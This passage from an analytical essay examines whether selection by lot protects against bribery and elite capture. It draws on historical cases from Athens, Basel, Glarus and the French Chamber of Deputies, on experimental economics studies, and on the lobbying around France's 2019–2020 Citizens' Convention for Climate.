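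A panel that matched the public perfectly on wealth could still have a majority who worked for the same company, since a large company employs people of every age and income. Organisers could ask volunteers who employs them, but this would miss people with other financial ties to a company. The algorithms also treat each entry in the pool as a separate person, which would be wrong if the pool included copies of a digital mind.

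The proofs also do not cover what members do after they are selected. If a company bribed 76 of a panel's 150 members the day after the draw, every theorem about their selection would still be true.

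## What happened when European states drew lots against bribery

Several European states turned to lotteries when people were paying for votes or verdicts. Their history provides some evidence of how rich people behave once real offices depend on a draw, which a proof about a selection algorithm can't provide.

### Athens and Florence

Much of what historians know about how the Athenians drew jurors comes from the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise that Aristotle or one of his pupils wrote in the fourth century BC. It reports that the first man to bribe a jury was Anytus, a general on trial for losing the fort at Pylos. By the time of the treatise, nobody knew who would judge a case until the day of the trial. Officials put would-be jurors' name tickets into rows of slots in an allotment machine and released black and white dice, one for each row. Everyone in a row served if its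 die was white and went home if it was black. Another draw assigned the jurors to courtrooms, so that nobody could fill a court with jurors he had chosen.

A public trial usually had about 500 jurors, so a defendant who wanted to buy a majority had to find and pay some 250 strangers between the morning draw and the vote. This looks like strong protection, but no figures survive on how much bribery it prevented.

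Athens is also a poor guide to later lotteries. Chollet and Fontaine (2017) call it an exceptional case in their introduction to *Expériences du tirage au sort en Suisse et en Europe*, a collection of historical studies. From the Middle Ages onwards, European states usually combined lots with elections, and democracy was at most a secondary aim. Chollet and Fontaine find that lots helped to keep the peace everywhere they were used, but that people have sometimes overestimated how well lots protect against corruption.

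Renaissance Florence drew officials' names from bags. *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development* (Geweke and Rost, 2025) cites research finding that this rotated power among the elite families until the Medici captured the system in the mid-fifteenth century. The Medici could leave the draw in place because their allies came to control which names went into the bags.

### Random groups in the French parliament

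Some nineteenth-century parliaments used lotteries to form the groups that chose committee members. In *Bridging the Gap* (2019), political scientists Alexandra Cirone and Brenda Van Coppenolle studied the budget committee of the French Chamber of Deputies, which rivalled the cabinet in influence. Every year, a lottery divided the roughly 580 deputies into 11 groups of about 53. Each group met, chose three of its members for the committee within hours, and disbanded.

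In *Cabinets, Committees, and Careers*, Cirone and Van Coppenolle used the random groups as a natural experiment and found that serving on the committee led deputies to do more work on budget legislation. Deputies who got in through a lucky draw were also more likely to become ministers later.

The lottery made it hard for a clique to arrange the result, since its members couldn't know which colleagues they would have to persuade. Landowners and owners of capital, such as factories, made up between 10% and 30% of the Chamber but on average less than 10% of the committee. Younger deputies and middle-class professionals were overrepresented. The professionals included bankers and lawyers, so the committee was not a cross-section of France.

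In 1910 the Chamber replaced the lottery with party lists, after an attempt to block the change failed by 300 votes to 196. Socialists and conservatives both tended to support the change, while the loosely organised Radicals in the centre, who had done well under the lottery, were less keen, so wealth doesn't explain who wanted it. Cirone and Van Coppenolle conclude that well-organised parties wanted to control the seats. Afterwards, landowners and factory owners became much more likely to get onto the committee, and deputies who had recently switched parties became less likely to.

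A random group of 53 deputies should have much the same preferences as the whole Chamber, so the lottery may not be what kept rich men off the committee. If the groups passed over landowners, that may be because most deputies preferred somebody else. Nobody recorded the groups' discussions, and deputies chose no budget committee without a lottery in those years. The comparison with party control also covers only one parliamentary term on each side of the reform, because the First World War soon disrupted French politics.

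Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, used a similar procedure with less success. Party groups began coordinating their choices inside the random divisions almost immediately, and by 1893 they had replaced the procedure with one that allotted committee seats in proportion to each party's size. Cirone and Van Coppenolle describe similar lotteries in Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands, and argue that they worked best while parties were weak. A lottery that only sorts voters into random groups gives little protection against an organization that has supporters in every group and can tell them how to vote.

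### How Basel made votes harder to buy

Basel offers better evidence because a similar city, Zurich, did not adopt lotteries. Both were Protestant textile centres with 10,000 to 15,000 inhabitants, and both governed the surrounding countryside. Each had a great council that met only occasionally and a small council that handled daily business. The real government in each city was a secret council of about a dozen men who also sat on the other two.

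Councillors usually served for life. When one died, the others elected his replacement, mostly by open vote. A candidate therefore knew whom to bribe and could check whether they had voted for him. In 1713 the clerk of Zurich's council claimed that a seat cost between 1,000 and 1,500 pounds in bribes. People made similar complaints in Basel, where the Burckhardt family held three of the four most important posts in 1666.

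In 1688 Basel introduced secret voting and began excluding a random third of the voters just before each election. A candidate might now bribe someone who was then excluded, but he could make up for this by bribing a few more people. Suppose 60 men were due to vote and the lot excluded 20. A candidate who had bribed 31 had only slightly better than an even chance of a majority among the remaining 40. If he had bribed 36, his chance was about 98%. Geweke and Rost report that the reform often just made corruption more expensive, and that politicians responded by bribing more people and watching more closely how they voted.

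An uprising in 1691 gave the great council the power to make laws but did not break the ruling families' hold on office. Dupuis relates in *Tirage au sort et politique dans la Suisse d’Ancien Régime* that in 1714 eight pastors who feared an unbearable oligarchy proposed filling political offices by lot. The great council agreed in 1718, after irregularities in the election of two civil servants came to light.

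Under the new rules, the lot excluded between half and two-thirds of the voters before an election. The rest drew numbered ballots that split them into three groups, and each group elected one candidate. A final draw picked the winner from the three candidates. In 1740 the city increased the number of groups and candidates to six. *Le sort ou la raison* (Mellina, 2021), a history of the lot in Switzerland, says that the person who drew the balls from the bag wore a glove so that he couldn't feel for a mark.

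A bribe now bought much less. Even a man who won over an entire voting group got only a one-in-three chance of the seat. If he was willing to pay 1,500 pounds for a certain win, that chance was worth about 500 pounds to him, and from 1740 a place on the shortlist of six was worth about 250. But these rules gave less protection against a large faction. If one family's supporters could win all three groups, they could fill the shortlist with their own candidates and get the seat whichever name was drawn.

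### What changed after 1718

Geweke and Rost collected records of 1,202 politicians in the two cities between 1666 and 1794. To measure how far a few families dominated a council, they treated everyone with the same surname as one family, squared each family's share of the seats, added up the squares and multiplied the total by 10,000. If 13 councillors all have different surnames, the result is

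13 × (1/13)² × 10,000 ≈ 769.

If four of the 13 are Burckhardts and the other nine have different surnames, it is

[(4/13)² + 9 × (1/13)²] × 10,000 ≈ 1,479.

They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change in another. Suppose that the index fell by 300 points in Basel after the reform and rose by 100 in Zurich over the same years. The estimated effect of the reform would be a fall of 400. This treats Zurich's change as the change Basel would have seen without lotteries, which is reasonable only if the two cities would otherwise have developed in the same way. Geweke and Rost also allowed for wars, internal conflicts, natural disasters, famines and epidemics, and for the shares of merchants and rentiers in each city's population. They counted officials and army officers as rentiers, along with people who lived off property and investments.

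Before 1718, families dominated Basel's secret council about as much as Zurich's, or more. Afterwards, they consistently dominated Basel's less than Zurich's. In the small council, a lasting difference between the cities appeared only in the decade that began in 1728. Some delay is unsurprising, since only about four of the council's 64 seats became vacant each year.

The occupations of the men at the top changed too. In the decades before 1718, merchants held no larger a share of the secret council in Basel than in Zurich. Afterwards they tended to hold a larger share in Basel, while the share of rentiers fell. One of the losers, Colonel Isaak Burckhardt, complained that an honest man or a scholar now had no advantage over "all those miserable merchants who are our Kings".

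Basel's trade also grew faster than Zurich's after the reform. Geweke and Rost tracked revenue per person from a tax on foreign trade and used the tax rate to work out the amount of trade. Neither revenue nor trade had differed significantly from Zurich's before the reform, and both then rose significantly relative to Zurich's. Basel's spending on roads, buildings and other infrastructure overtook Zurich's only after 1740. Geweke and Rost advise caution about that result because the spending had begun to rise before the reform.

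Geweke and Rost tested whether trade had grown first and brought merchants to power by making them richer. They reran their analysis as if the reforms had happened 20 or 30 years earlier. With these earlier dates, the estimated effects on trade were smaller, absent or negative, which suggests that the boom didn't start before the lotteries. They also counted official documents in Basel that promoted growth, such as a trade treaty with Austria in 1724, and found more of them per decade after 1718. No comparable collection exists for Zurich, so this increase might have happened there too.

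### How far to trust the comparison

The study covers more than a century but compares only one city that drew lots with one that didn't. If anything else happened in Basel alone after 1718, its effects could look like those of the lottery.

Basel was also more receptive to lotteries than Zurich. Its pastors campaigned for them, while Zurich's clergy preached against reform. Basel's great council had gained the power to change election rules in 1691, whereas Zurich's councillors considered a lottery after an uprising in 1713 and rejected it. A city with such determined reformers might have reduced the old families' power even without lotteries. Geweke and Rost acknowledge that the choice to reform wasn't random and that they found no reliable way to correct for this.

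Zurich also changed its rules, which complicates the comparison with Basel. In 1713 it barred members of its small council from actively managing a trading business. This probably discouraged merchants from seeking office, and their share of Zurich's secret council fell at about that time. Some of Basel's apparent success in promoting merchants may therefore be due to Zurich's rule.

Citizenship might also matter, because only citizens could join the councils. Basel admitted 1,643 new citizens between 1696 and 1798, while Zurich admitted two in the eighteenth century. Geweke and Rost say that the number of people eligible for office stayed fairly stable in both cities, but those eligible in Basel could still have included more people with new surnames.

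The evidence includes no direct measure of bribery, but family concentration fell, as one would expect if bribes stopped working. Peter Ochs, a Basel politician of the 1790s, called the lottery "a dam against obvious bribery". The mathematician Johann Bernoulli wrote in 1718 that it had delighted all honest people, but that was too early to know whether it would work. The evidence makes it likely that Basel's lotteries weakened the dominant families. The evidence that they caused the growth in trade is weaker, since most of that growth came after 1740, more than twenty years after the main reform.

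### Which rich men gained

The lotteries did little for people outside the elite. Councillors still chose the candidates, and Geweke and Rost found that craftsmen's chances of reaching the top did not improve. Merchants' share of the small council didn't rise significantly either, but merchants already on it became more likely to move up to the secret council.

One reason is that fewer men now tried to make a career in government, since a man could spend years working his way up and then lose the final draw, perhaps several times. Bagg expects lotteries to protect officials by removing the pressures of a political career, and something like that may have happened in Basel. But rich men, such as merchants with a business to live on, could take the risk of losing the draw most easily.

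Merchants also had an interest in low taxes on trade, and these taxes fell as merchants came to dominate the councils. Lower taxes may have been good policy, since trade grew so much that the city's revenue rose anyway, but they also benefited merchants. Among people who paid more than a small amount of the trade tax, the average payment rose from the equivalent of 27 grams of gold in 1650 to 75 grams in 1759, a sign of how much their businesses had grown.

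Basel's lottery made it harder for one rich family to buy office at the expense of another, but it didn't stop rich men from governing in their own interest. Geweke and Rost describe the reform as a way to keep a balance among elite families. The lottery may also have kept the peace. Basel had no major uprising after 1691, while Zurich had revolts in 1713 and 1777.

### Glarus and the golden ball

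Selection by lot had been spreading through Switzerland for decades before Basel began choosing its councillors that way. According to Mellina, the alpine canton of Glarus adopted it first, in 1640, and Fribourg, Bern, Schaffhausen, Geneva, Schwyz and Zug followed before 1700. The historian Aurèle Dupuis examines Glarus and Schwyz in a chapter of Chollet and Fontaine's volume, and his account is much less encouraging than the account of Basel.

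Male citizens in Glarus met once a year in an open-air assembly, where they elected officials by a show of hands. This was far more democratic than Basel's system, but candidates still bought votes with banquets, drink, presents and promises. The canton banned this in 1540, and somebody wrote in the margin of the law that the ban counted for less than nothing. Fines of 50 florins, introduced in 1581, didn't work either.

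The canton then made the payments official by setting a price for each office, which the winner had to pay before taking up his post. A third of the money went to the voters and the rest to the treasury. Many citizens saw such payments as their fair share of the profits of government, since governing a subject territory could make an official rich.

The Protestant part of the canton added a lottery in 1640, after its richest citizen, Hans Heinrich Elsiner, proposed it. For most offices, the assembly elected eight candidates, four from the area around the main town and two each from the north and the south. They stood in the middle of the crowd while a child gave each a ball wrapped in black. Seven balls were silver, and whoever unwrapped the golden one won. The canton left its highest office, the Landammann, out of the draw.

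Rich men had good reasons to like this system. A chronicle from 1714 mentions a wealthy citizen who had lost much of his fortune competing for votes, and says the lottery was meant mainly to restrain such contests among the richest. A candidate would spend less on an election he had only a one-in-eight chance of winning. But the official fee remained, so a poor man who got the golden ball would still have had to raise the money.

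Candidates also found a cheaper way to buy an office. In 1764 the assembly forbade them to exchange balls after the draw, on pain of losing their honour and their office, so some of them had very probably been trading. Before the lottery was introduced, a man had to win over a majority of the assembly. Once candidates could swap balls, he had to pay only the person holding the golden one, and he could wait until after the draw to avoid wasting his money.

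Dupuis also mentions Johann Zwicky, who won the draw for deputy head of the canton five times in a row and held the office from 1696 to 1726. There were only three candidates for this post, so the chance that a particular man on the shortlist would win five consecutive fair draws is

(1/3)⁵ = 1/243.

A former cantonal archivist wrote sarcastically of the miraculous workings of chance. Zwicky may well have cheated, or his rivals may have agreed to let him win. But the ban on swapping balls is better evidence of fraud than his streak, which is weaker evidence than it looks because people remember him for being so lucky. The canton would have held about 17 of these draws between 1640 and 1744, when it increased the number of candidates to five. If the assembly always put the sitting deputy back on the shortlist, the chance that someone would win five in a row during that period was about 11%.

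Other rules protected the leading families. Many offices were held for life, so vacancies were rare, and a committee could reject a man chosen by lot. The historians Jon Mathieu and Hans Rudolf Stauffacher, cited by Dupuis, concluded that the lottery reduced competition among these families and brought them closer together. The lottery may have made bribery less ruinous for them without making it easier for anyone else to govern.

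Schwyz, another canton with an open-air assembly, tried lotteries in 1692. Its assembly elected three candidates for each office and then chose one of them by lot. Unlike Glarus, it did this for the highest office too. Opponents soon brought back ordinary elections, and in 1706 the assembly refused to return to the lottery. In 1718, the year Basel adopted its shortlist of three, Schwyz banned the practice and put a price of 100 ducats on the head of anyone who proposed it again.

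### The peasant who won a governorship

Glarus took the opposite course in 1791, when its Protestant assembly decided to fill several offices, including chancellor and messenger, by drawing lots among all citizens without electing candidates first. Two years later the assembly added some governorships of subject territories. This was a purer lottery than any in Basel. Nobody had to apply, and in principle a farm labourer had the same chance as a magistrate.

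The canton borrowed the method from a draw for French school scholarships. Officials put the names of all male citizens aged sixteen or over into one butter churn and an equal number of slips into another. Eight of the slips had numbers and the rest were blank. Two magistrates turned the churns and drew a name and a slip together until eight names had come out with numbered slips. Another draw among those eight decided who got the office. With about 5,000 citizens, the first round of draws took three days.

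The result excited people but changed very little. One winner, a peasant named Heinrich Ries from near the village of Linthal, drew the post of governor of Werdenberg, a territory that Glarus ruled. The post brought in a large income, but Ries had to pay about 5,500 florins before he could take it up. Dupuis estimates that this equalled 25,000 days' pay at the average wage, or more than 80 years' pay for someone who worked 300 days a year. Ries couldn't pay, so he sold the post to Johann Heinrich Freitag, a magistrate who had already served as a governor.

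Almost all of the fee went to the voters. Each of the 5,000 voters received one florin, or four to five days' wages, and the arsenals and treasuries received about 400 florins between them. Candidates had once paid for votes before an election, but the law now required the winner, for whom nobody had voted, to pay every voter afterwards.

Ries wasn't unusual. After the first draw in 1791, the new chancellor sold his office for 4,000 florins, and the man chosen as envoy to one of the Italian-speaking territories sold his for 1,500. The chancellor's price was about 18,000 days' pay by Dupuis's conversion. A French traveller, Raoul Rochette, watched one of these draws in 1820 and heard that a poor herdsman had won while up in the mountains with his animals. Rochette remarked that Glarus had found a way to enjoy the whims of chance without danger.

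He meant danger to the ruling families, who kept their power. The lot decided which citizen would receive a windfall, but who governed still depended on the sale that followed. Mellina describes the arrangement as a financial lottery, and citizens may have wanted one. Dupuis's thesis, *Expériences de tirage au sort en Suisse, 17ème-19ème siècles*, presents the 1791 draw as an unprecedented attempt by ordinary people to share in the common good. The draw shared out some of the money from public office but not the power, though a peasant family that received 4,000 florins had good reason to be pleased.

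### Fees and resale

The draw itself may have been perfectly fair. Nobody needed to rig it, because an office that its winner can sell tends to go to whoever will pay most for it, however the state first assigns it. That buyer is usually already rich, expects to profit from the office, or both.

To put a peasant in office and keep him there, Glarus would have had to abolish the fee and ban resale, and probably also pay governors a salary and stop them from profiting so much from their territories. If it had banned resale but kept the fee, Ries would have had to refuse the governorship, and the officials would have had to keep drawing until they reached someone with 5,500 florins. If it had abolished only the fee, Ries could have afforded to serve, but a rich man could still have offered him more for the office than he would otherwise earn in decades.

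Glarus's constitution of 1836 abolished the sale of offices and offices for life, but it also abolished the lottery. According to Dupuis, people by then associated drawing lots so closely with buying offices that the lottery had no place in a democratic reform. The canton therefore never tried a lottery among all citizens under rules that might have let poor winners serve.

Modern proposals avoid the worst of these mistakes. A juror can't sell her seat, and Guerrero would pay his legislators well instead of charging them. But the cost of serving can act as a fee even when no law imposes one. A café owner who would lose her customers during three years in a legislature faces a much smaller version of Ries's problem, and she too may have to let someone richer take her place.

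A ban on selling seats also doesn't stop members from selling their votes. Freitag had to take over the governorship to get its income, but a company that wants a weaker pollution law doesn't need a seat, because it can pay a member for her vote.

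## Experiments on bribery, leaders chosen by lot and talk in small groups

A company that pays a member for her vote has to trust her, because it can't take her to court if she keeps the money and votes as she pleases. It can refuse to deal with her again, but that matters little if she will never hold office again. Economists have studied this problem with games in which students can bribe each other with real money. Researchers have also compared leaders chosen by lot with leaders who won a contest, and measured whether better-off people persuade the others in group discussions.

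### Why a briber needs a lasting relationship

In 1998 the German government issued a directive to rotate officials regularly in posts exposed to corruption. The economist Klaus Abbink ran an experiment at the University of Bonn to test whether rotation reduces bribery. He reported it in *Staff Rotation* (1999), and the journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004.

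In each of 30 rounds, one player acted as a firm and another as an official. The firm could offer the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, and paid two more to make an offer. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each player 36 talers, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out, so a pair that bribed in every round had about a 9% chance of losing everything.

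A bribe of six talers leads to these payoffs:

| | Firm | Official |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest choice | 36 | 36 |
| Bribe, and the official returns the favour | 48 | 48 |
| Bribe, and the official chooses honestly anyway | 28 | 54 |

An official who has taken the money gains six talers by cheating the firm. If the two will never meet again, the firm should expect this and offer nothing. But if they meet in the next round, the firm can punish her by keeping its money, and she will earn 36 talers instead of 48, losing twice what she gained by cheating. Perfectly calculating players would still expect her to cheat in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first, but the students in Abbink's experiment didn't play that way.

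His 54 participants, most of them students, met a randomly chosen partner each round and never knew who it was. He compared them with 36 people who had played the same game with one partner throughout. Firms' average offer fell from 2.93 talers with fixed partners to 1.65 with changing partners, and the share of rounds in which officials chose the harmful option fell from 43.3% to 14.3%.

Officials were about as likely to refuse a bribe when partners changed as in fixed pairs, but they were less likely to do what the firm had paid for. Firms also lost the power to reward them. In fixed pairs, a firm offered 3.43 talers more after a harmful choice than after an honest one, compared with 1.20 more when partners changed. Rotation worked mainly by making bribes a bad investment for firms.

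The comparison is weaker because Abbink took the results for fixed pairs from an earlier experiment instead of dividing one group of students between the two versions. Later studies support his result, though they agree more about officials than about firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they faced strangers. German firms seem to have anticipated this, since they offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

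### When the payment comes after the vote

Someone who serves once on a short-lived panel is like an official who never meets the same firm twice, so the experiments support Bagg's short juries and, to a lesser extent, Guerrero's three-year legislatures.

But Abbink's firms had to pay first, whereas a real company could pay later. Suppose a firm promises an official six talers and holds back three until she has decided. She would then receive nine talers for choosing the harmful option, which is more than the six she gives up by choosing it. She would no longer have a reason to cheat, but the firm would, because it could keep the last three talers once it had what it wanted.

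The trade group that Landa and Pevnick imagine would pay what it had promised, to protect its reputation with future members. In Abbink's game, no firm could earn a reputation for keeping its word, because participants learned nothing about what happened in other pairs. His results therefore show that a briber has trouble when he and the official won't deal with each other again and he has no reputation to protect, but not that he has trouble when only the official is new.

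Abbink notes that bribery has influenced votes on where to hold the Olympic Games, even though the city and the committee member have no further dealings after the vote.

Government officials who rotate between posts still have careers and superiors. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, some customs services regularly move staff between offices to prevent corruption. A corrupt manager could sell the most lucrative postings, much as the winners in Glarus sold their offices. A public draw for each posting would remove that power. The rotation experiments didn't test this advantage of a lottery.

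### Are leaders chosen by lot less selfish?

Supporters of selection by lot often say that it keeps leaders humble. Leaders chosen this way know they were lucky, so they may be less likely than the winners of a contest to think they deserve their power and whatever they can get from it. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on 864 students in Zurich. Katja Rost worked on both this experiment and the study of Basel's councils.

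The students formed 144 groups of six and answered 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the person with the highest score became leader. Another third drew the leader by lot from all six members. The rest drew the leader by lot from the three highest scorers. Berger and colleagues modelled this last method on the way the University of Basel appointed professors in the eighteenth century.

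Each leader then divided money between herself and the other five. She could give everyone 210 units, worth about $23, or take 220 and leave the others 190 each. Two even more selfish options gave her 270 units and the others 130 each, or 370 units and the others only 10 each. The last option reduced the group's total to 420 units, from 1,260 under the equal split.

Berger and colleagues expected lotteries to restrain overconfident leaders in particular, meaning those who overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The table shows how many leaders chose one of the two selfish options. The last column is the total minus the overconfident leaders.

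| How the group got its leader | All leaders | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 15 of 48 (31%) | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Lot among the top three | 13 of 48 (27%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
| Lot among all six | 14 of 48 (29%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |

Among overconfident leaders, the mixed method was followed by much less selfishness than the contest. The plain lottery, which is closer to what Guerrero and Landemore propose, had no statistically significant effect on them. Across all leaders, the three methods produced almost the same amount of selfishness, because the mixed method was associated with more selfish choices among people who weren't overconfident. Berger and colleagues say those people fall outside their research question, but they matter just as much in deciding how to choose lawmakers, since a state can't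 apply a lottery only to the overconfident.

Another difficulty is that leaders estimated their own scores after learning that they had been chosen. Winning the contest might have raised those estimates. If so, the "overconfident" leaders in the contest groups were different sorts of people from those in the lottery groups. Collecting the estimates before announcing the leaders would have made the test cleaner.

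Few people thought the contest winners had earned a bigger share, even though the winners had answered 15.5 questions correctly on average, compared with 12.1 for leaders chosen by the mixed method and 11.8 for those chosen by plain lottery. Berger and colleagues told another 168 people how one kind of leader had won the post and how well such leaders had scored, then asked which split was most appropriate. Only 7% of those who heard about the contest approved of a selfish option, so the leaders who took one were breaking a norm that most people shared.

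A quiz is also a poor imitation of an election, in which people run because they want power. Berger and colleagues note that contests may select too many overconfident people, which their experiment couldn't test. If so, a lottery might reduce selfishness by changing who gets power, even if it doesn't make any individual humbler. The experiment also didn't test whether a lottery reduces bribery, since nobody offered these leaders anything.

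### Do richer members pull the group their way?

A lottery can seat a cleaner next to a company director, but the director may be more used to speaking in meetings. If he persuades everyone else, the panel will hold the opinions of the wealthier half of the public, even though its members were drawn from the whole public.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for this in 21 Deliberative Polls, which together had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Participants answered an anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. For each group and each issue, Luskin and colleagues placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

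D = (group's average after − group's average before) × R,

where R is 1 if the advantaged members' average was originally above the group's, and −1 if it was below. A positive D means that the group moved in the direction of its advantaged members.

Suppose a group discusses a wealth tax, and support is measured from 0 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support). The group starts at 0.60 and its richer members at 0.50. If the group ends at 0.57, D is (0.57 − 0.60) × (−1) = 0.03, a small move towards the richer members. If it ends at 0.63, D is −0.03.

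Over 2,601 combinations of group and issue, the average D for income was less than 0.0005. It was 0.008 for men compared with women, and −0.013 for more educated people compared with less educated people. The education figure is about the size of the shift in a group of 20 if three members each moved by a tenth of the scale. On each measure, fewer than half of the groups moved towards the advantaged. Participants did change their minds, by an average of 0.20, so stubbornness doesn't explain the result.

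This is good evidence that ordinary differences in income needn't decide a discussion. It is weaker evidence about great wealth, because Luskin and colleagues counted everyone above the median as advantaged on income, which in a typical group would have included teachers and electricians. An average for all of them also can't show whether one director had unusual influence, particularly if the other well-off members disagreed with him. Speakers who all worked for the same industry would not cancel each other out the way well-off people arguing on opposite sides tend to.

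The design of the events probably helped too. Moderators discouraged shows of hands, and groups didn't have to reach a decision. Luskin and colleagues think this is partly why Deliberative Polls avoid distortions sometimes found in other group discussions. James Fishkin, one of the four authors, devised the method and may be inclined to favour it, but this explanation is a reason to doubt that their result extends to a lottocracy, because a legislature has to vote and its members would soon know who was on which side.

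### Speaking time and persuasion

Researchers can also measure influence by recording who speaks and for how long. The differences are large when people decide for themselves whether to speak. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) estimates that about one in 1,000 registered voters speaks at a city council meeting in a given year, and that older residents and white residents are more likely to speak and women are less likely.

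Even when members are chosen by lot, some may talk more than others. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) cites earlier reports that white people and men say more than others in face-to-face deliberation. Organisers can reduce such gaps. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014 and mixed politicians with randomly chosen citizens, took deliberate steps to include women. According to *Women's voices in a deliberative assembly* (2021), women took part more than men in its small groups, which had facilitators. Neither the topic nor the number of women at the table made a difference.

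Software can limit speaking time more strictly. The platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) keeps participants' microphones off until they reach the front of a visible queue, then gives each speaker 45 seconds by default. Anyone who wants to speak again must rejoin at the back. A rule like this would limit how much a talkative lawyer, or a digital mind that never tired, could say.

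Equal speaking time doesn't guarantee equal influence, however. Suppose a retired banker talks for 20 minutes and persuades no one, while a nurse talks for two and changes three people's minds. He would seem dominant if researchers measured only speaking time, even though she had more influence on the group's opinions. If each spoke for ten minutes, the banker might persuade more people because he has had more practice at making a case.

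Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, scored what people said as well as whether they spoke. Contributions scored higher on their index if, for example, speakers gave reasons for their claims. Working-class participants were less likely to make high-scoring contributions. They may have been at a real disadvantage in argument, or the index may favour the way educated people talk.

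Giving reasons does seem to matter. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied 617 participants in an online event held with 38 American colleges and similar institutions in 2021. The participants met in 116 groups, each of which discussed several proposals. A language model scored 6,232 statements for whether the speaker supported a proposal, gave examples to justify the view, or said something new. Support was scored from 0 for opposition to 2 for support, and each extra point in a group's average score went with a rise of 1.60 points, out of ten, in the group's support for the proposal afterwards. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views better, but novelty made no clear difference.

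On average, 28.4% of the group said nothing about a proposal. Their opinions also moved with the discussion, by 1.19 points for each extra point of expressed support. A record of speaking time would show that these people had no influence on others, but not how much others had influenced them.

Goyal and colleagues point out that they can't tell cause from effect. If the briefing materials had already convinced most of a group, its members would speak in favour of the proposal and also report more support afterwards, even if nobody persuaded anyone. Changes of opinion are also hard to interpret when richer members know more about the subject. Lindell cites studies suggesting that people with less knowledge change their opinions more. A poorer member who moves towards a richer member's view may have deferred to that person, or may have learned from the experts something the richer member already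 knew.

### Small stakes and missing lobbyists

The sums in the bribery games were tiny. At Abbink's exchange rate, a bribe of six talers cost the firm about nine euro cents, and the average participant took home about €18. His instructions described the game in neutral terms, without mentioning bribery or officials.

Real stakes could make people more or less likely to take a bribe than they are in an experiment. A member who risks prison and disgrace may refuse money that a student would accept in a game. But a shipbuilder that stands to gain $300 million from a contract can offer enough to pay off the member's mortgage, whereas Abbink's firms could never offer more than nine talers. Those firms also couldn't threaten an official, hire a go-between or find out which officials were in debt. Students who have played a game for an hour are poor substitutes for lobbyists who have spent decades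 learning to do these things.

The studies of discussion involved real political questions, but they compare members with one another, so they can miss anything that moves the whole group at once. If an industry wrote the briefing and chose the experts, rich and poor members might all move towards its position, and the average D could still be close to zero.

Meta collaborated on two other events that Goyal and colleagues analysed, both of them deliberations about its own business. The first, in 2022, covered safety and governance in the metaverse, the virtual worlds that Meta was then developing, and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. Another 6,101 people, assigned at random to a control group, only answered the questionnaires. In the control group, about 65% of pairs of people kept the same order on a typical question, meaning that the person more in favour at first was still more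 in favour later. Among those who deliberated, about 62% of pairs did. The difference was small, but it went in the same direction on 69 of 71 questions.

That comparison measures the combined effect of the briefing, the experts and the discussion. It gives no reason to think that Meta slanted anything, but it couldn't have shown a slant either, because everyone who deliberated received the same kind of balanced materials. To find out how far a wealthy organiser can steer a panel, researchers would have to give some groups a company's briefing and others an independent one, and compare the groups' conclusions.

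## How lobbyists have dealt with modern citizens' assemblies

Researchers can observe professional lobbyists in citizens' assemblies, which they couldn't do in the bribery games. The best-documented case is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met from October 2019 to June 2020 and proposed rules that car makers, airlines, advertisers and food companies strongly opposed. Most other assemblies have had too little power to concern lobbyists.

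### The promise to the French convention

The convention grew out of the Yellow Vest protests, which began in late 2018. Protesters occupied roundabouts across France, angry about a planned rise in the carbon tax, lower speed limits on country roads and tax cuts for the rich. President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national debate and then, in April 2019, announced the convention, a climate assembly that a group of activists had asked for. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) is the main source for this history. It was written by about thirty researchers, including Landemore, who had permission to observe the sessions.

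The organisers generated 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and used quotas for traits such as age, education and type of job to fill 150 places. Members received €84 a day, plus money for childcare and lost income. The government had planned to spend €4.5 million, but the final cost was €6.7 million, or about €45,000 per place.

The prime minister asked the members how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government. In return, he wanted proposals precise enough to become law, and six legal experts helped the members write them. Nothing bound him to keep the promise, but it gave the convention much more weight than an advisory assembly usually has.

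### Who chose the experts

A governance committee ran the convention. The prime minister picked its two chairs, both from think tanks, and they appointed 13 more people from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Members of the convention also took turns filling two seats on the committee. The committee chose the outside speakers and divided the work into five subjects, such as transport and food. These subjects were mostly about how people use energy, so the members hardly discussed how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power.

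Guerrero would draw experts at random from an accredited pool. The French committee chose them largely as it liked, and Giraudet and colleagues saw several problems. The committee didn't always explain its choices or make clear which speakers were academics and which were advocates. Members sometimes didn't get the speakers they asked for. Speakers took turns and couldn't challenge each other's evidence. Some of the experts who helped with the drafting pushed their own ideas, and one of the committee's chairs spoke to the members as an expert. These problems mattered because 92% of the 65 members who answered a survey at the final session named outside experts among their most important sources.

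The members could still overrule the organisers. At the second session, economists were discussing the pros and cons of the carbon tax when a few members interrupted, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. The subject never came up again, although at least 72 members had favoured a higher tax when the convention began. But the episode also suggests that a few determined people could keep a subject off the agenda on an industry's behalf.

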